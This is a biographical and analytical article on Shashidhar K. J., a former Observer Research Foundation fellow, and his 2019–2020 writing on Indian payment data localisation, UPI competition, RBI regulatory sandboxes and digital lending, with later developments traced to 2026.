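# Shashidhar K. J.: career and writing on Indian technology policy

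## Career: journalism and the Observer Research Foundation

Shashidhar K. J. is a former fellow of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian public policy think tank. He has written on technology policy in India, mainly on digital payments and their regulation. His known ORF publications, dated July 2019 to December 2020, cover the storage of Indians' payment data, competition between payment apps, supervised testing of new financial products, and online lending. His name also appears in print as "Shashidhar K.J.", "Shashidhar KJ" and "Shashidhar K J", so a search for one spelling can miss some of his work.

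Almost nothing is on record about Shashidhar K. J. from before 2019. Brief searches of MediaNama, an Indian news site on technology policy, and of other outlets found no journalism byline and no statement of his education. *Shashidhar K J*, his profile on the website of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank, is three sentences long and covers only his post and research interests. It is therefore unclear whether he worked as a journalist before joining ORF.

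### The Observer Research Foundation

ORF's stated purpose is to "influence the formulation of policies" for a strong and prosperous India, which it pursues through research and public events. Its papers on regulators usually end with recommendations for the regulator, as Shashidhar's longest known paper does.

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) website lists locations in Delhi, Kolkata, Mumbai, the Middle East and America, and has English, Hindi, Marathi and Bengali editions. The site also has a page on funding, headed "Declaration of Contributions". ORF sorts its publications by format. Shashidhar's known pieces include a short article in the "Expert Speak" series, two commentaries in Marathi (the main language of Mumbai's state, Maharashtra) and one issue brief (a longer paper with endnotes).

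### Posts and dates

The earliest ORF byline found is from 22 July 2019, on an article about the dispute between India and the United States over data storage (Shashidhar and Parpiani 2019). The co-author, Kashish Parpiani, was another regular ORF contributor. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation whose work the article cites, hosts a copy that does not state either author's position. On 30 July ORF published a Marathi commentary by both writers on the same dispute, probably a version of the first article. An English piece under Shashidhar's name alone, about the cashback offers of the payment app Google Pay, followed on 28 October 2019.

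*Regulatory Sandboxes* (Shashidhar, 2020), an issue brief published in May 2020, ends with an author's note that describes him as "Associate Fellow at ORF, Mumbai". Five of its endnotes cite his own conversations in October 2019 with officials of India's central bank who asked for anonymity. ORF hosted a discussion on the same subject that month with people from fintech firms, banks and the Maharashtra government. So he was working on the brief about seven months before it came out. The interviews are not evidence of an earlier career in news, since policy researchers as well as reporters interview unnamed officials.

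The undated profile gives a different title, in the past tense, saying that Shashidhar "was a Visiting Fellow". He probably moved from Associate Fellow to Visiting Fellow at some point after May 2020 and then left, since organisations tend to keep a former colleague's last title on their profile, though it is a guess that ORF does this. No document was found that dates the change of title or his departure, or that mentions a later position.

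Dated records show that Shashidhar was publishing with ORF by July 2019, was an Associate Fellow in May 2020, and still had new work appearing there in December 2020. ORF's website does not reliably show when he left. The last piece with his name under the tag "digital payments" is a Marathi commentary on digital lending, dated 28 December 2020, but the tag is incomplete. It omits his May 2020 brief, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, which discusses digital payments at length. The web version of the brief is instead tagged with ballistic missiles, North Korea and submarines, which must be a filing error. It also has a publication date of 24 May 2023, although the citation beneath the summary gives May 2020, so relying on the web date alone would add three years to his ORF career.

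### The subjects

According to the profile, his research areas are telecommunications, media, fintech, digital payment systems and net neutrality. The known ORF pieces all concern payments, financial data or lending, and none is mainly about net neutrality or the media. He may have written about those subjects in pieces filed under other tags or released by other publishers.

Net neutrality is the principle that a telecom company should treat all internet traffic alike. Stanford CIS's *Reliance Jio Pushes for Network Slicing in IMT Spectrum Auction* defines it to mean that a site must not load faster or slower depending on whether its owner pays the telecom company. India had adopted the principle a year before Shashidhar's first known ORF article. According to PTI's *Net Neutrality*, the Department of Telecommunications issued directives against discriminatory treatment of content in July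 2018 and then wrote the rule into operators' licences.

The argument has since moved to 5G. The operator Reliance Jio has asked India's telecom regulator for flexibility over "network slicing", which divides one physical network into several virtual ones with different levels of service. Jio presents slicing as technical innovation and points out that the US regulator repealed its neutrality rules. Net neutrality activists in the United States feared that operators would use similar flexibility under 5G to create fast lanes for chosen kinds of app.

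Fintech, or financial technology, means financial services built on new software, such as mobile wallets, payment apps and online lending. A traditional bank settles payments, turns short-term deposits into long-term loans, spreads risk and decides who gets capital. Fintech firms tend to do only one of these jobs, a process the Reserve Bank of India calls "unbundling" in an article in its Bulletin. The article suggests that such firms could become a fourth segment of the Indian financial system alongside the various classes of bank. Shashidhar wrote that more than 2,000 fintech firms had been set up in India since 2013, and cited a ranking that placed the country second in the world for fintech adoption.

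Most of his known work discusses the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank. The RBI regulates banks and payment systems, which gives it power over technology companies that are not banks.

One good example is the mobile wallet, an account held with the issuer that the customer loads with money and spends from by phone. Shashidhar recounts that wallets developed in India in the late 2000s, before there were clear rules for them, and that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) then issued guidelines, including a cap on how much money a wallet could hold. The cap limited the damage that a failure could do to the wider financial system. The RBI's *RBI advisory on E-wallets* (2017) reminded the public that a non-bank company also needs the central bank's authorisation, under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007, to issue a wallet for buying from third parties or sending money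 within India. Only permitted banks may issue wallets that also allow cash withdrawals. The RBI's view of a payment product can therefore determine whether a start-up can build a business on it.

With the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), unlike a wallet, the money stays in the customer's bank account until the moment of payment. The customer links the account to an app, the app sends an instruction through UPI, and the funds go straight from one bank account to another. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, launched it on 11 April 2016 for instant payments that the payer sends ("push") or that the payee requests and the payer approves ("pull") (NPCI 2016). Raghuram Rajan, then the RBI's governor, took part in the launch. Kawale, in *The UPI of 2016 and today are completely different*, reports an estimate by NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, that UPI has 400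 to 450 million users a month, with room to grow past one billion.

In China and Kenya, SUERF's *The organisation of digital payments in India* explains, people took up digital payments largely through dominant private systems, or "walled gardens". In India, many firms offer apps on one shared system, UPI. Even so, Google Pay and PhonePe hold very large shares of the market, an advantage SUERF links to their wider user base and heavier spending on marketing and promotion.

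## Payment data and payment apps: the articles of 2019

On 6 April 2018 the RBI told every operator of a payment system in India to store its payment data "only in India". This was a strict form of data localisation, which requires companies to store certain data inside the country. In a two-sentence justification in the order, *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), the RBI said that not all operators stored their data in India, and that to monitor them better it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to data held by them and their contractors.

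Operators had six months to comply with the order. They had to report compliance by 15 October 2018 and submit an outside audit, approved by their boards, by the end of December. According to Business Standard's *Payment firms must return data to India for storage within 24 hours*, the United States government and American companies lobbied hard against the order, saying it would raise infrastructure costs and hurt investment plans.

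### What the order covers

The RBI answered operators' practical questions on 26 June 2019 in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nearly all the data a payment generates must stay in India: the customer's name, phone number and national identity number, the account details of both sides, PINs and one-time passwords, and the amount and time of the transaction. Every operator with an RBI authorisation must comply, and is also responsible for its payment gateways and other contractors.

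Foreign firms got most of their relief from being allowed to process payment data abroad, even though they had to store it in India. Suppose a customer in Mumbai pays a shop in Delhi with a card from an American network. The network may send the details to a data centre in Singapore for processing, but it must then bring the data back to India and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is shorter. It cannot keep that copy to handle later disputes, so staff who deal with a disputed charge have to fetch the record from India.

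The rule is looser if the same customer pays a hotel in Paris, because a copy of the Indian part of the transaction may also be stored abroad. The 2018 order had allowed this only for the "foreign leg", so this was a concession by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). The RBI also let foreign banks that already had permission continue storing banking data abroad, but not data on payments within India. A foreign regulator may see payment data if the RBI approves.

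### The article of July 2019

ORF published "Easing the US-India divergence on data localisation" on 22 July 2019, less than four weeks after these answers. Shashidhar and Parpiani called the clarification a welcome relief for companies, but noted that the RBI had yet to put it into a formal directive.

Their account of the order is imprecise in places. They date the clarification to eight months after the order, but it came more than fourteen months after. Eight months is roughly the time between the October deadline and the clarification. They write of the payment data "of Indians", though the duty depends on the payment system, not the payer's nationality. They also write that the order was aimed particularly at American companies such as Mastercard, Visa and Google. The RBI named no company in the order and also addressed it to Indian co-operative and rural banks, but firms that kept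 their records in data centres abroad plainly had the most to change.

In 2019 India had no general privacy law. The Personal Data Protection Bill was still under debate, and individual regulators were writing their own localisation rules. Shashidhar and Parpiani argue that this led to a "blurring of jurisdictions". They cite a Centre for Internet & Society paper that lists ten localisation measures, in fields including health, telecommunications, e-commerce and insurance. Some required a local copy of the data, and others set conditions on transfers abroad that were strict enough to have much the same effect.

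Ten rules in different industries do not by themselves prove that regulators were interfering with each other, and the article has no example of a company facing two conflicting rules. The missing privacy law is a more serious problem, and would be one even if every regulator kept to its own field. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors in April that the company would not store sensitive data in countries where governments could "forcibly get access" to it. Media reports then suggested that WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, would obey the RBI in order to start its payments business. The state would then have easy access to the payment records of WhatsApp's Indian users before Parliament had passed a general law on what it could do with them.

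Security is one of the usual reasons for localisation. Shashidhar and Parpiani reply that even when companies store data in India, the security agencies have no legal framework for accessing it. They are right that storing data in the country does not in itself give anyone the authority to read it. A police force that wants records from a data centre in Mumbai still needs a law that sets out who may ask, for what, and with whose approval.

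But this is a weak objection to the RBI's order in particular. The RBI issued the order under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act and wanted the data to supervise payment companies, not to help the police. That is a reasonable purpose. If a payment system fails or someone steals from it, the regulator needs the full records quickly, and they are harder to get from a foreign server under foreign law.

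The requirement to store data "only" in India is harder to justify. A complete copy in India would give the RBI everything it needs, even if another copy exists in Singapore. Mastercard makes a similar complaint in ThePrint's *Mastercard concerned India's strict data rules may hinder fraud detection*, saying that storage without mirror sites overseas "takes away the capability to see the broader world". A defender of the order could answer that a company will take better care of its sole record than of a duplicate it keeps for the regulator. The RBI did not make that argument in the order or in its later answers, and regular audits of the duplicate might solve the problem.

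Shashidhar and Parpiani also reject the slogan "data is the new oil", which they think underlies much Indian policy. On this view, data that Indians generate is a natural resource that the state should protect by keeping it in India. They object that data, unlike oil, is not limited in quantity. One could add that any number of companies can use the same payment record at once, which is not true of a barrel of oil, so a copy abroad does not leave India with less.

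The economic case for Indian control of data does not depend on the slogan, which is a bad analogy. The case is about who profits from data, so it would hold even if data were unlimited. India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, called data a new form of wealth and wanted room for India to make its own rules. At the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, India stayed out of a declaration track that promoted free data flows, partly because it might rule out policies for building a digital industry. IT for Change, an Indian non-governmental organisation, has since made a similar argument to the US trade authorities, saying that countries must be free to write rules that strengthen domestic competition and spread "data dividends" in the public interest.

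The argument is a better one for competition law or taxation than for a storage rule, though. An American card network that stores its records in Mumbai still owns the business and collects the fees, and it can even process the payments abroad. Local storage brings India some spending on data centres but does little to change who earns the rest of the money from payments.

### Trade talks and the proposed working group

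The second half of the article places the dispute within relations between the two countries. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the American government, had listed the RBI's rule as a trade barrier in its 2019 report. It argued that such barriers often hurt local firms most, because they lose access to foreign digital services. Shashidhar and Parpiani wrote that this could sound like "sardonic preaching" from an administration that was itself imposing punitive tariffs. Their criticism of the administration's inconsistency is fair, but the USTR's economic argument could still be right.

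They worried more that trade disputes would harm cooperation on defence and diplomacy. For years the two governments had played down these disputes to protect the strategic relationship, a habit they call the "Carter mantra" after Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary. By mid-2019 this was becoming harder. The United States had withdrawn India's trade preferences as a developing country, and India had put retaliatory tariffs on 28 American products. Reports then appeared that the United States might limit any country that "does data localisation" to about 15 percent of its H-1B visas for skilled workers. Indians were receiving about 70 percent of the 85,000 issued each year.

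Both governments moved to ease tensions. On a visit to New Delhi, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo denied the visa reports. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, took data protection out of the draft e-commerce policy and left it to the IT ministry. Shashidhar and Parpiani wanted more of this "compartmentalisation". They also proposed a joint working group on data localisation, with members from government and business. It could grow out of two existing forums, the India-US Commercial Dialogue and the India-US CEO Forum.

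Keeping the dispute separate from visas and defence was sensible, since the possible damage was far greater than anything at stake in the storage of card records. But India has less reason to compromise if Washington never ties the dispute to something India wants.

The working group is the less convincing half of the proposal. The RBI wrote the rule, and the article does not explain how a group that grew out of two business forums would get a central bank to change it. Talks had already failed. Shashidhar and Parpiani describe a closed meeting in October 2018 between the RBI and the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, which represents American companies. The meeting broke down, and the forum accused the RBI of bias for relying heavily on advice from iSPIRT, an Indian software think tank that favoured keeping data in India.

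However, the RBI issued its June 2019 answers after operators had repeatedly asked for guidance, and the answers allowed payment data to be processed abroad and some copies to be kept there. Consultation could probably win more adjustments of that size, but it was much less likely to remove the word "only".

### The order and the privacy law since 2019

In 2021 the RBI began to punish companies that had not complied with its storage rule. From May, it barred American Express and Diners Club from adding new customers, as PaymentsJournal's *RBI's 2021 Ban on Amex and Diner's Club* recounts. A ban on Mastercard for the same reason began on 22 July, according to ITPro's *Mastercard banned from taking on new customers in India*.

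The government withdrew the Personal Data Protection Bill, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 took its place. Rediff (2026) reports that, under the Act's accompanying Rules, the government may restrict transfers of personal data to a particular country if it gives notice. Most companies therefore have no general duty to keep data in India. In *Data localisation is not a binary question*, Tampi advises firms outside banking, financial services and insurance that no blanket localisation rule applies to them.

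India now has the general privacy law that Shashidhar and Parpiani complained it lacked, but payment companies must also follow their own regulator's storage rule. According to Rediff's *US raises concerns over India's data protection, internet shutdown policies* (2026), the USTR reads the Act and Rules as allowing a sector's own regulations to prevail where they protect data better.

The RBI's order still stands. The USTR listed it again as a barrier in its report of 31 March 2026, complaining that such storage requirements make it harder to detect fraud and secure global networks. The complaint has some merit, though the 24-hour allowance weakens it. A network can check an Indian payment against its worldwide data while processing it abroad, but it cannot keep the record there afterwards, so it may miss fraud that shows up only when analysts compare months of payments across several countries.

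India and the United States have kept negotiating despite the dispute. On 6 February 2026 they issued a joint statement on a framework for an interim trade agreement, as The Economic Times reports in *USTR lists India's UPI and data rules as trade barriers*. Less than eight weeks later, the United States again listed the storage rule as a trade barrier.

### Google Pay and competition among UPI apps

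In October 2019, Shashidhar published "The weaponisation of cashbacks on UPI by Google Pay". The Observer Research Foundation listing has no summary of the article, and the title alone is not enough to reconstruct its argument.

Competition among UPI apps has since become part of the trade dispute too. The USTR's 2026 report cites a planned limit on any one app's market share and the difficulty American payment companies have competing on UPI with RuPay, a card network that NPCI also runs. Business Today's *US flags non-level playing field in India's UPI* (2026) describes the limit as a continuing concern for foreign firms.

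NPCI announced the limit in November 2020, barring any outside app from starting more than 30 percent of UPI transactions, measured over the preceding three months. An app that reaches the limit must stop signing up new users, but its existing users can keep using it. In October 2026, PhonePe had 45.1 percent of transactions and Google Pay 31.9 percent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). Their combined share had fallen by about eight percentage points in two years, though NPCI had never enforced the limit on them. NPCI has postponed their deadline twice, and people familiar with the matter expect it to do so again before the current one expires on 31 December 2026.

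## Regulatory sandboxes and digital lending: the work of 2020

Shashidhar's longest known paper, "Regulatory Sandboxes: Decoding India's Attempt to Regulate Fintech Disruption", came out in May 2020 as ORF Issue Brief 361. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited test of a new product with real customers, under a regulator's supervision and with some rules relaxed. Shashidhar welcomed the RBI's planned sandbox, but argued that Indian regulators also needed a standing office where firms could ask what the rules required of them, which would be cheaper than a sandbox.

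### How a sandbox works

The term "sandbox" comes from software, where engineers run an untested program cut off from the rest of the system so that a fault does no damage. Shashidhar notes that the financial version is riskier because the product is already live and involves customers' real money.

A firm applies with a product and usually a list of rules that prevent its sale. If the regulator accepts, the two agree on the limits of the test and what would count as success. The firm then serves a few customers and reports the results. These give the regulator some evidence for deciding whether the product can go on sale under the ordinary rules, the rules should change, or the idea should be dropped.

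Shashidhar traced the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Project Catalyst, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau started in 2012, and its current form to a scheme that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up in 2015. He counted 46 sandbox initiatives worldwide, at various stages.

The British results he cites look good. About 75 percent of the firms in the FCA's first group completed their tests, and 90 percent of those, or roughly two-thirds of the group, went on to a wider launch. More than 40 percent attracted investment during or after testing. But the FCA chooses whom to admit (29 of 99 applicants in its fifth group, in 2019), and firms good enough to be chosen might have found investors anyway. Canlon, an insurance firm, is only one case, but its experience is more informative because it compares two routes to market. Canlon reported that the sandbox process took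 about a month, against seven to twelve months for an ordinary application.

Shashidhar weighs these benefits against several drawbacks. Customers in a test may have less protection than usual. In Singapore, for instance, consumer dispute resolution rules do not cover sandbox firms, though the firms must tell customers about the test and its main risks. Customers may also mistake a firm's place in the sandbox for the regulator's endorsement. Competitors outside the sandbox can fairly complain that a lender inside it may be allowed to hold less capital than they must. Sandboxes are also expensive to run, with regulators reporting budgets from $25,000 to more than $1 million and between one and 25 full-time staff.

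### The Reserve Bank's design

The RBI issued its final framework on 13 August 2019, after feedback from around 69 fintech firms, banks, government departments and others, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Announces First Cohort Under Regulatory Sandbox* (2019). Under it, tests should ordinarily finish within six months, as in Britain, while Thailand, Taiwan, Malaysia and Australia allowed twelve.

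To enter the sandbox, a firm needed a net worth of INR 25 lakh (2.5 million rupees), half the INR 50 lakh in the RBI's draft. The draft had also admitted only companies that met the government's definition of a start-up, which included being less than ten years old. The final version dropped this condition, and Shashidhar approved, arguing that larger and older companies also bring out new products. The brief's main text dates the draft to April 2018, but its endnote gives 18 April 2019, which is probably right.

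The RBI was willing to relax requirements on liquidity, board composition, management experience and financial soundness, but not those on customer privacy, the storage of payment data, identity checks or money laundering. So a small company with an inexperienced board could join the sandbox, but it still had to follow the payment-data order.

The RBI took applicants in cohorts, each with a theme. It opened the first on 4 November 2019 for retail payments, including contactless payments, payments without an internet connection, and services for the simpler "feature phones" that an estimated 550 million Indians still used. A theme lets a regulator direct firms towards a problem it wants solved, but a firm with a good idea on another subject has to wait.

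Some details come only from Shashidhar's conversations with RBI officials in October 2019. The officials called the relaxed entry criteria a "sea change". They planned to have three people work with all the admitted firms, and considered the FCA's practice of giving each firm its own case officer too costly. They would consider a helpline only after the first cycle. The officials are a good source for the RBI's intentions, but they were describing their own institution's work, so they are a poor source on whether the scheme was generous.

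The officials also explained why each fintech firm had to partner with an institution that the RBI already regulated, normally a bank. The bank could expand a successful product, and the RBI could supervise the test through the bank. This suits the RBI but is awkward for a start-up whose product competes with banks, because it must first persuade one of them to help. Shashidhar reports the officials' reasons without pressing this objection, although fintech firms raised a similar one at ORF's own meeting.

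Shashidhar openly disagreed with the RBI's decision to exclude crypto assets, crypto trading and initial coin offerings (sales of new digital tokens to raise money) from its sandbox framework. He thought that India should ideally allow supervised tests, because it might otherwise fall behind countries with more permissive rules. His case was helped by the Supreme Court's decision in March 2020 to overturn the RBI's ban on banks serving crypto businesses. A sandbox could have shown whether an exchange kept customers' assets safe or checked their identities properly. It would have shown much less about speculation, one of the regulators' main worries, because a few hundred customers are too few to move a global price. There was also no agreement on who should run such a test. The RBI is responsible for cryptocurrency if it is a currency, and the securities regulator is responsible if it is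 a security.

### Britain and the other Indian regulators

The FCA runs one sandbox for most financial products, while in India each regulator was building its own. The FCA's 2019 group included travel insurance for people with heart disease, proposed by the British Heart Foundation, and an identity-checking service from Diro Labs.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) opened its sandbox to entities already registered with it. Such an entity could use a fintech firm's technology but remained solely responsible for the test. SEBI was also considering a limited registration for outside firms. The Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) accepted any applicant with an innovation in insurance, as long as the applicant could demonstrate it and was not just seeking a waiver. IRDAI set no fixed period for tests, which ended when the product passed 10,000 customers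 or INR 50 lakh in premiums, or on another measure IRDAI chose.

IRDAI's limit has some merit, since the harm a bad insurance product can do depends more on how many people buy it than on how many months it is on sale. Separate sandboxes cause problems for products that fall under more than one regulator. An app that lends money and sells the borrower insurance on the loan would come under both the RBI and IRDAI, which have different rules for entering and ending a test. RBI officials conceded that the regulators needed a common forum. Shashidhar suggested learning from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which acts as the first point of contact for products that also concern the securities and insurance regulators.

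### Sandboxes compared with innovation offices

An innovation office, or innovation hub, is a permanent unit at a regulator that advises firms on the rules without running live tests. Shashidhar based his case for having one largely on a 2019 survey of 31 regulators in 28 countries by the World Bank Group and CGAP, a body that works on financial inclusion. The sandboxes in the survey had received 522 applications and accepted 200 firms, while the innovation hubs had received 1,889 and accepted 1,390. He concluded that hubs were "far more effective".

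The acceptance rates, 38 percent for sandboxes and 74 percent for hubs, do not show which regulates better. Accepting a firm into a sandbox means months of supervision and some risk to the public, while accepting one into a hub may mean little more than agreeing to a meeting. A sandbox regulator ought to turn away products that are not ready and firms that need no waiver, so a 100 percent acceptance rate would be alarming. The hubs did reach about seven times as many firms, which matters if the aim is to talk to the industry. Comparing the two as regulation would require knowing how many firms reached the market lawfully, how long it took them, what it cost the regulator and how many customers lost money.

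Shashidhar also concludes from the survey that firms gained more from guidance than from waivers. The chart he reproduces counts the services that regulators said they offered. It is good evidence that guidance is common, but it doesn't show that guidance helps firms more than waivers do, because the survey did not question firms. The same problem affects his statement that firms gained most from "test and learn", the practice of trying a product on a few customers and studying the results. That statement rests on a question about regulatory discretions that only 18 of the 31 regulators answered.

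His argument from cost is better. Citing a guide by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and others, he writes that regulators can answer most questions that arise in a sandbox without a live test. This is plausible, since a knowledgeable official can tell a start-up in an afternoon whether its app needs a wallet licence. But offline payments need a live test, because the phone cannot check the balance with the bank, and nobody will know how often customers overspend until some of them try it. The RBI had put such products in its first cohort. It needed both official guidance and live tests, but many more firms have questions that guidance can answer than questions that require a test.

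In the brief, Shashidhar also questions the purpose of sandboxes. Many regulators set them up to increase competition, which is not always part of their legal mandate. Shashidhar points out that the RBI's main functions are issuing banknotes, keeping reserves and maintaining monetary and price stability. An RBI sandbox could still help keep payments safe, but it would be a mistake to judge it by how many new competitors it produced.

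### The October 2019 meeting and the recommendations

ORF held its discussion of the sandbox in Mumbai on 9 October 2019, eight weeks after the final framework came out and too late to influence the design. Four of the 21 listed participants were from ORF. At least ten of the others came from companies such as PayPal India and Fino Payments Bank, or from firms that advise businesses. The rest included officials from Maharashtra and a journalist. None of those listed came from the RBI, SEBI, IRDAI or a consumer group.

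The meeting is therefore useful for learning what the industry found difficult. One participant described a foreign client that wanted to supply fraud detection to an Indian licensee but needed to process the payment data on servers in Europe. The deal collapsed over compliance costs and uncertainty about Indian data law. Another complained that wallets had been refused access to UPI and faced stricter identity checks, even though they could hold only small sums. Several participants thought that the RBI wrote too many detailed rules and too few principles. Shashidhar notes that detailed rules are clear but firms can obey them while ignoring their purpose, and that principles leave firms guessing how the regulator will judge them.

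The participants all agreed that regulation should follow the business model. People who run the businesses could be expected to hold this view, and the brief includes a counterexample, the RBI's cap on wallet balances.

Participants at the meeting disagreed about how approachable the RBI was. Those close to banks said it always listened, and that fintech firms should find a bank to work with. Others said young firms were not being heard. The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not who said it, so readers cannot tell how many were on each side.

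Five recommendations came out of the discussion:

1. Regulators should harmonise their sandboxes and build channels of communication between them.
2. They should increase their own capacity, since three RBI officers could not keep up with the whole of fintech.
3. They should set up a formal office to follow new developments, answer innovators' questions and advise on compliance.
4. They should join international networks of regulators to share knowledge.
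5. They should keep up with the changing law on data and privacy.

Shashidhar adds that a sandbox cannot replace consultation, and that regulators should use the test results to inform policy. The case for the third recommendation is the strongest. A recent graduate with an idea for a payment app may not know which rules apply, and a six-month supervised test is a slow and costly way to find out. An office that answers such questions would help the industry, and the RBI would learn about new products before they had millions of users.

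### Artificial intelligence and the privacy bill

Very little of the brief is about artificial intelligence. The RBI listed AI and machine learning among the technologies it would admit to its sandbox. Shashidhar writes that the Personal Data Protection Bill separately allowed a new Data Protection Authority to create sandboxes for AI, machine learning and other emerging technology in the public interest. Firms in these sandboxes could be broadly exempted from having to state a clear and specific purpose for using personal data, and from limits on collecting and keeping it.

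He found it unclear whether a firm in the RBI's sandbox would also get these exemptions. They would have made a large difference, because a lender testing an AI credit model could perhaps have gathered customers' data without saying exactly what it was for, even though the RBI's framework required it to protect their privacy. The brief's endnote for this passage leads to a page about the Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of regulators, instead of the bill, so his account of the clause has no usable citation. The question became moot when the government withdrew the bill.

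### What happened by 2026

The RBI widened its sandbox from retail payments to cross-border payments, a theme it reopened in September 2022 for applications at any time ("on tap"), according to Compfie's *Press release on Regulatory Sandbox* (2022). The lending cohort that the brief had anticipated also took place, and five products for lending to small businesses completed their tests, according to Outlook Business' *Five MSME Lending Products Complete Test Phase Under RBI's Regulatory Sandbox Scheme*. One belonged to the Small Industries Development Bank of India, a public bank that the draft's start-ups-only rule would have excluded. A fourth cohort dealt with financial fraud.

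The fifth cohort of the Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) sandbox had no theme. It opened in October 2023 and drew 22 applications, of which the RBI chose five, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox* (2024). One was a tool for predicting loan defaults. Testing began in August 2024. A year later, the RBI found that one product from the Indian Banks' Digital Infrastructure Company, whose partners included ICICI Bank, was viable, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox* (2025).

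One product out of 22 applications is a small yield, though a test that exposes a weak product is still useful. The cohort's length is harder to defend, because almost 22 months from opening to result is a long time for a start-up living on its investors' money. Success also does not bring a general licence, though banks and other regulated firms may consider adopting the product, subject to the usual rules. Since April 2025, the Reserve Bank of India has accepted applications on any theme at any time, so firms at least no longer have to wait for a cohort to open.

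The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an RBI subsidiary, is a partial counterpart to the recommended formal office. Despite its name, it differs from the survey's "innovation hubs" in that it builds technology, a separate service from telling small firms whether their products are legal. Its work includes the Unified Lending Interface, a platform that Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025) describes as giving lenders authenticated data from many sources through a single connection.

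The RBI's language has moved closer to Shashidhar's position. In Business Standard's *Fintech a valuable partner in building financial system of future* (2026), Governor Sanjay Malhotra cites the sandbox, the hub and regular dialogue with firms as signs of a belief in "continuous, open and constructive engagement". IANS's *Fintechs should not outrun regulation, transparency can enable faster, durable scale* (2026) reports that two days later he told fintech firms to use sandboxes and pilots early, rather than grow first and seek forgiveness afterwards. He also asked them to treat customer data as a fiduciary responsibility, meaning something they hold on the customer's behalf. This doesn't show that the brief influenced the RBI, since regulators in many countries were saying similar things. A governor's speech is also weak evidence of how quickly the RBI replies to start-ups.

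India has meanwhile gained another separate sandbox, this one for telecommunications. Its rules came into force on 21 October 2026, as Business Standard's *Centre notifies new telecom sandbox rules for testing emerging technologies* (2026) reports. They allow tests of up to 24 months, four times the RBI's usual period, with extensions of up to a year at a time. The government must consult the telecom regulator before waiving any part of the law under which that regulator works, a modest form of the coordination the brief called for. The rules also address some of the concerns about customers raised in the brief by requiring firms to explain the test, obtain consent beforehand and charge users nothing for taking part.

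### The commentary on digital lending

The title of Shashidhar's Marathi commentary of 28 December 2020 means roughly "The decade of digital loans begins". The Observer Research Foundation also lists an English article under his name from six days earlier, "The 2020s will be decade of digital lending with payments as steppingstone", which is probably the original. The English title indicates that he expected payments to lead to lending, but the titles alone do not show his reasons or what regulation he wanted.

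On 13 January 2021, two or three weeks after the commentary appeared, the RBI set up a working group on digital lending, including loans made through online platforms and mobile apps. The RBI wrote in *Reserve Bank constitutes a Working Group on digital lending* (2021) that fintech had gone in a few years from a "peripheral supporting role" to the core of how financial products were designed, priced and delivered. Nothing connects the group to the commentary, and a central bank is unlikely to have formed one in response to such a recent article.

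The Observer Research Foundation also lists a later piece by him in Marathi, dated 28 April 2021. Its title means roughly "Towards secure digital transactions".
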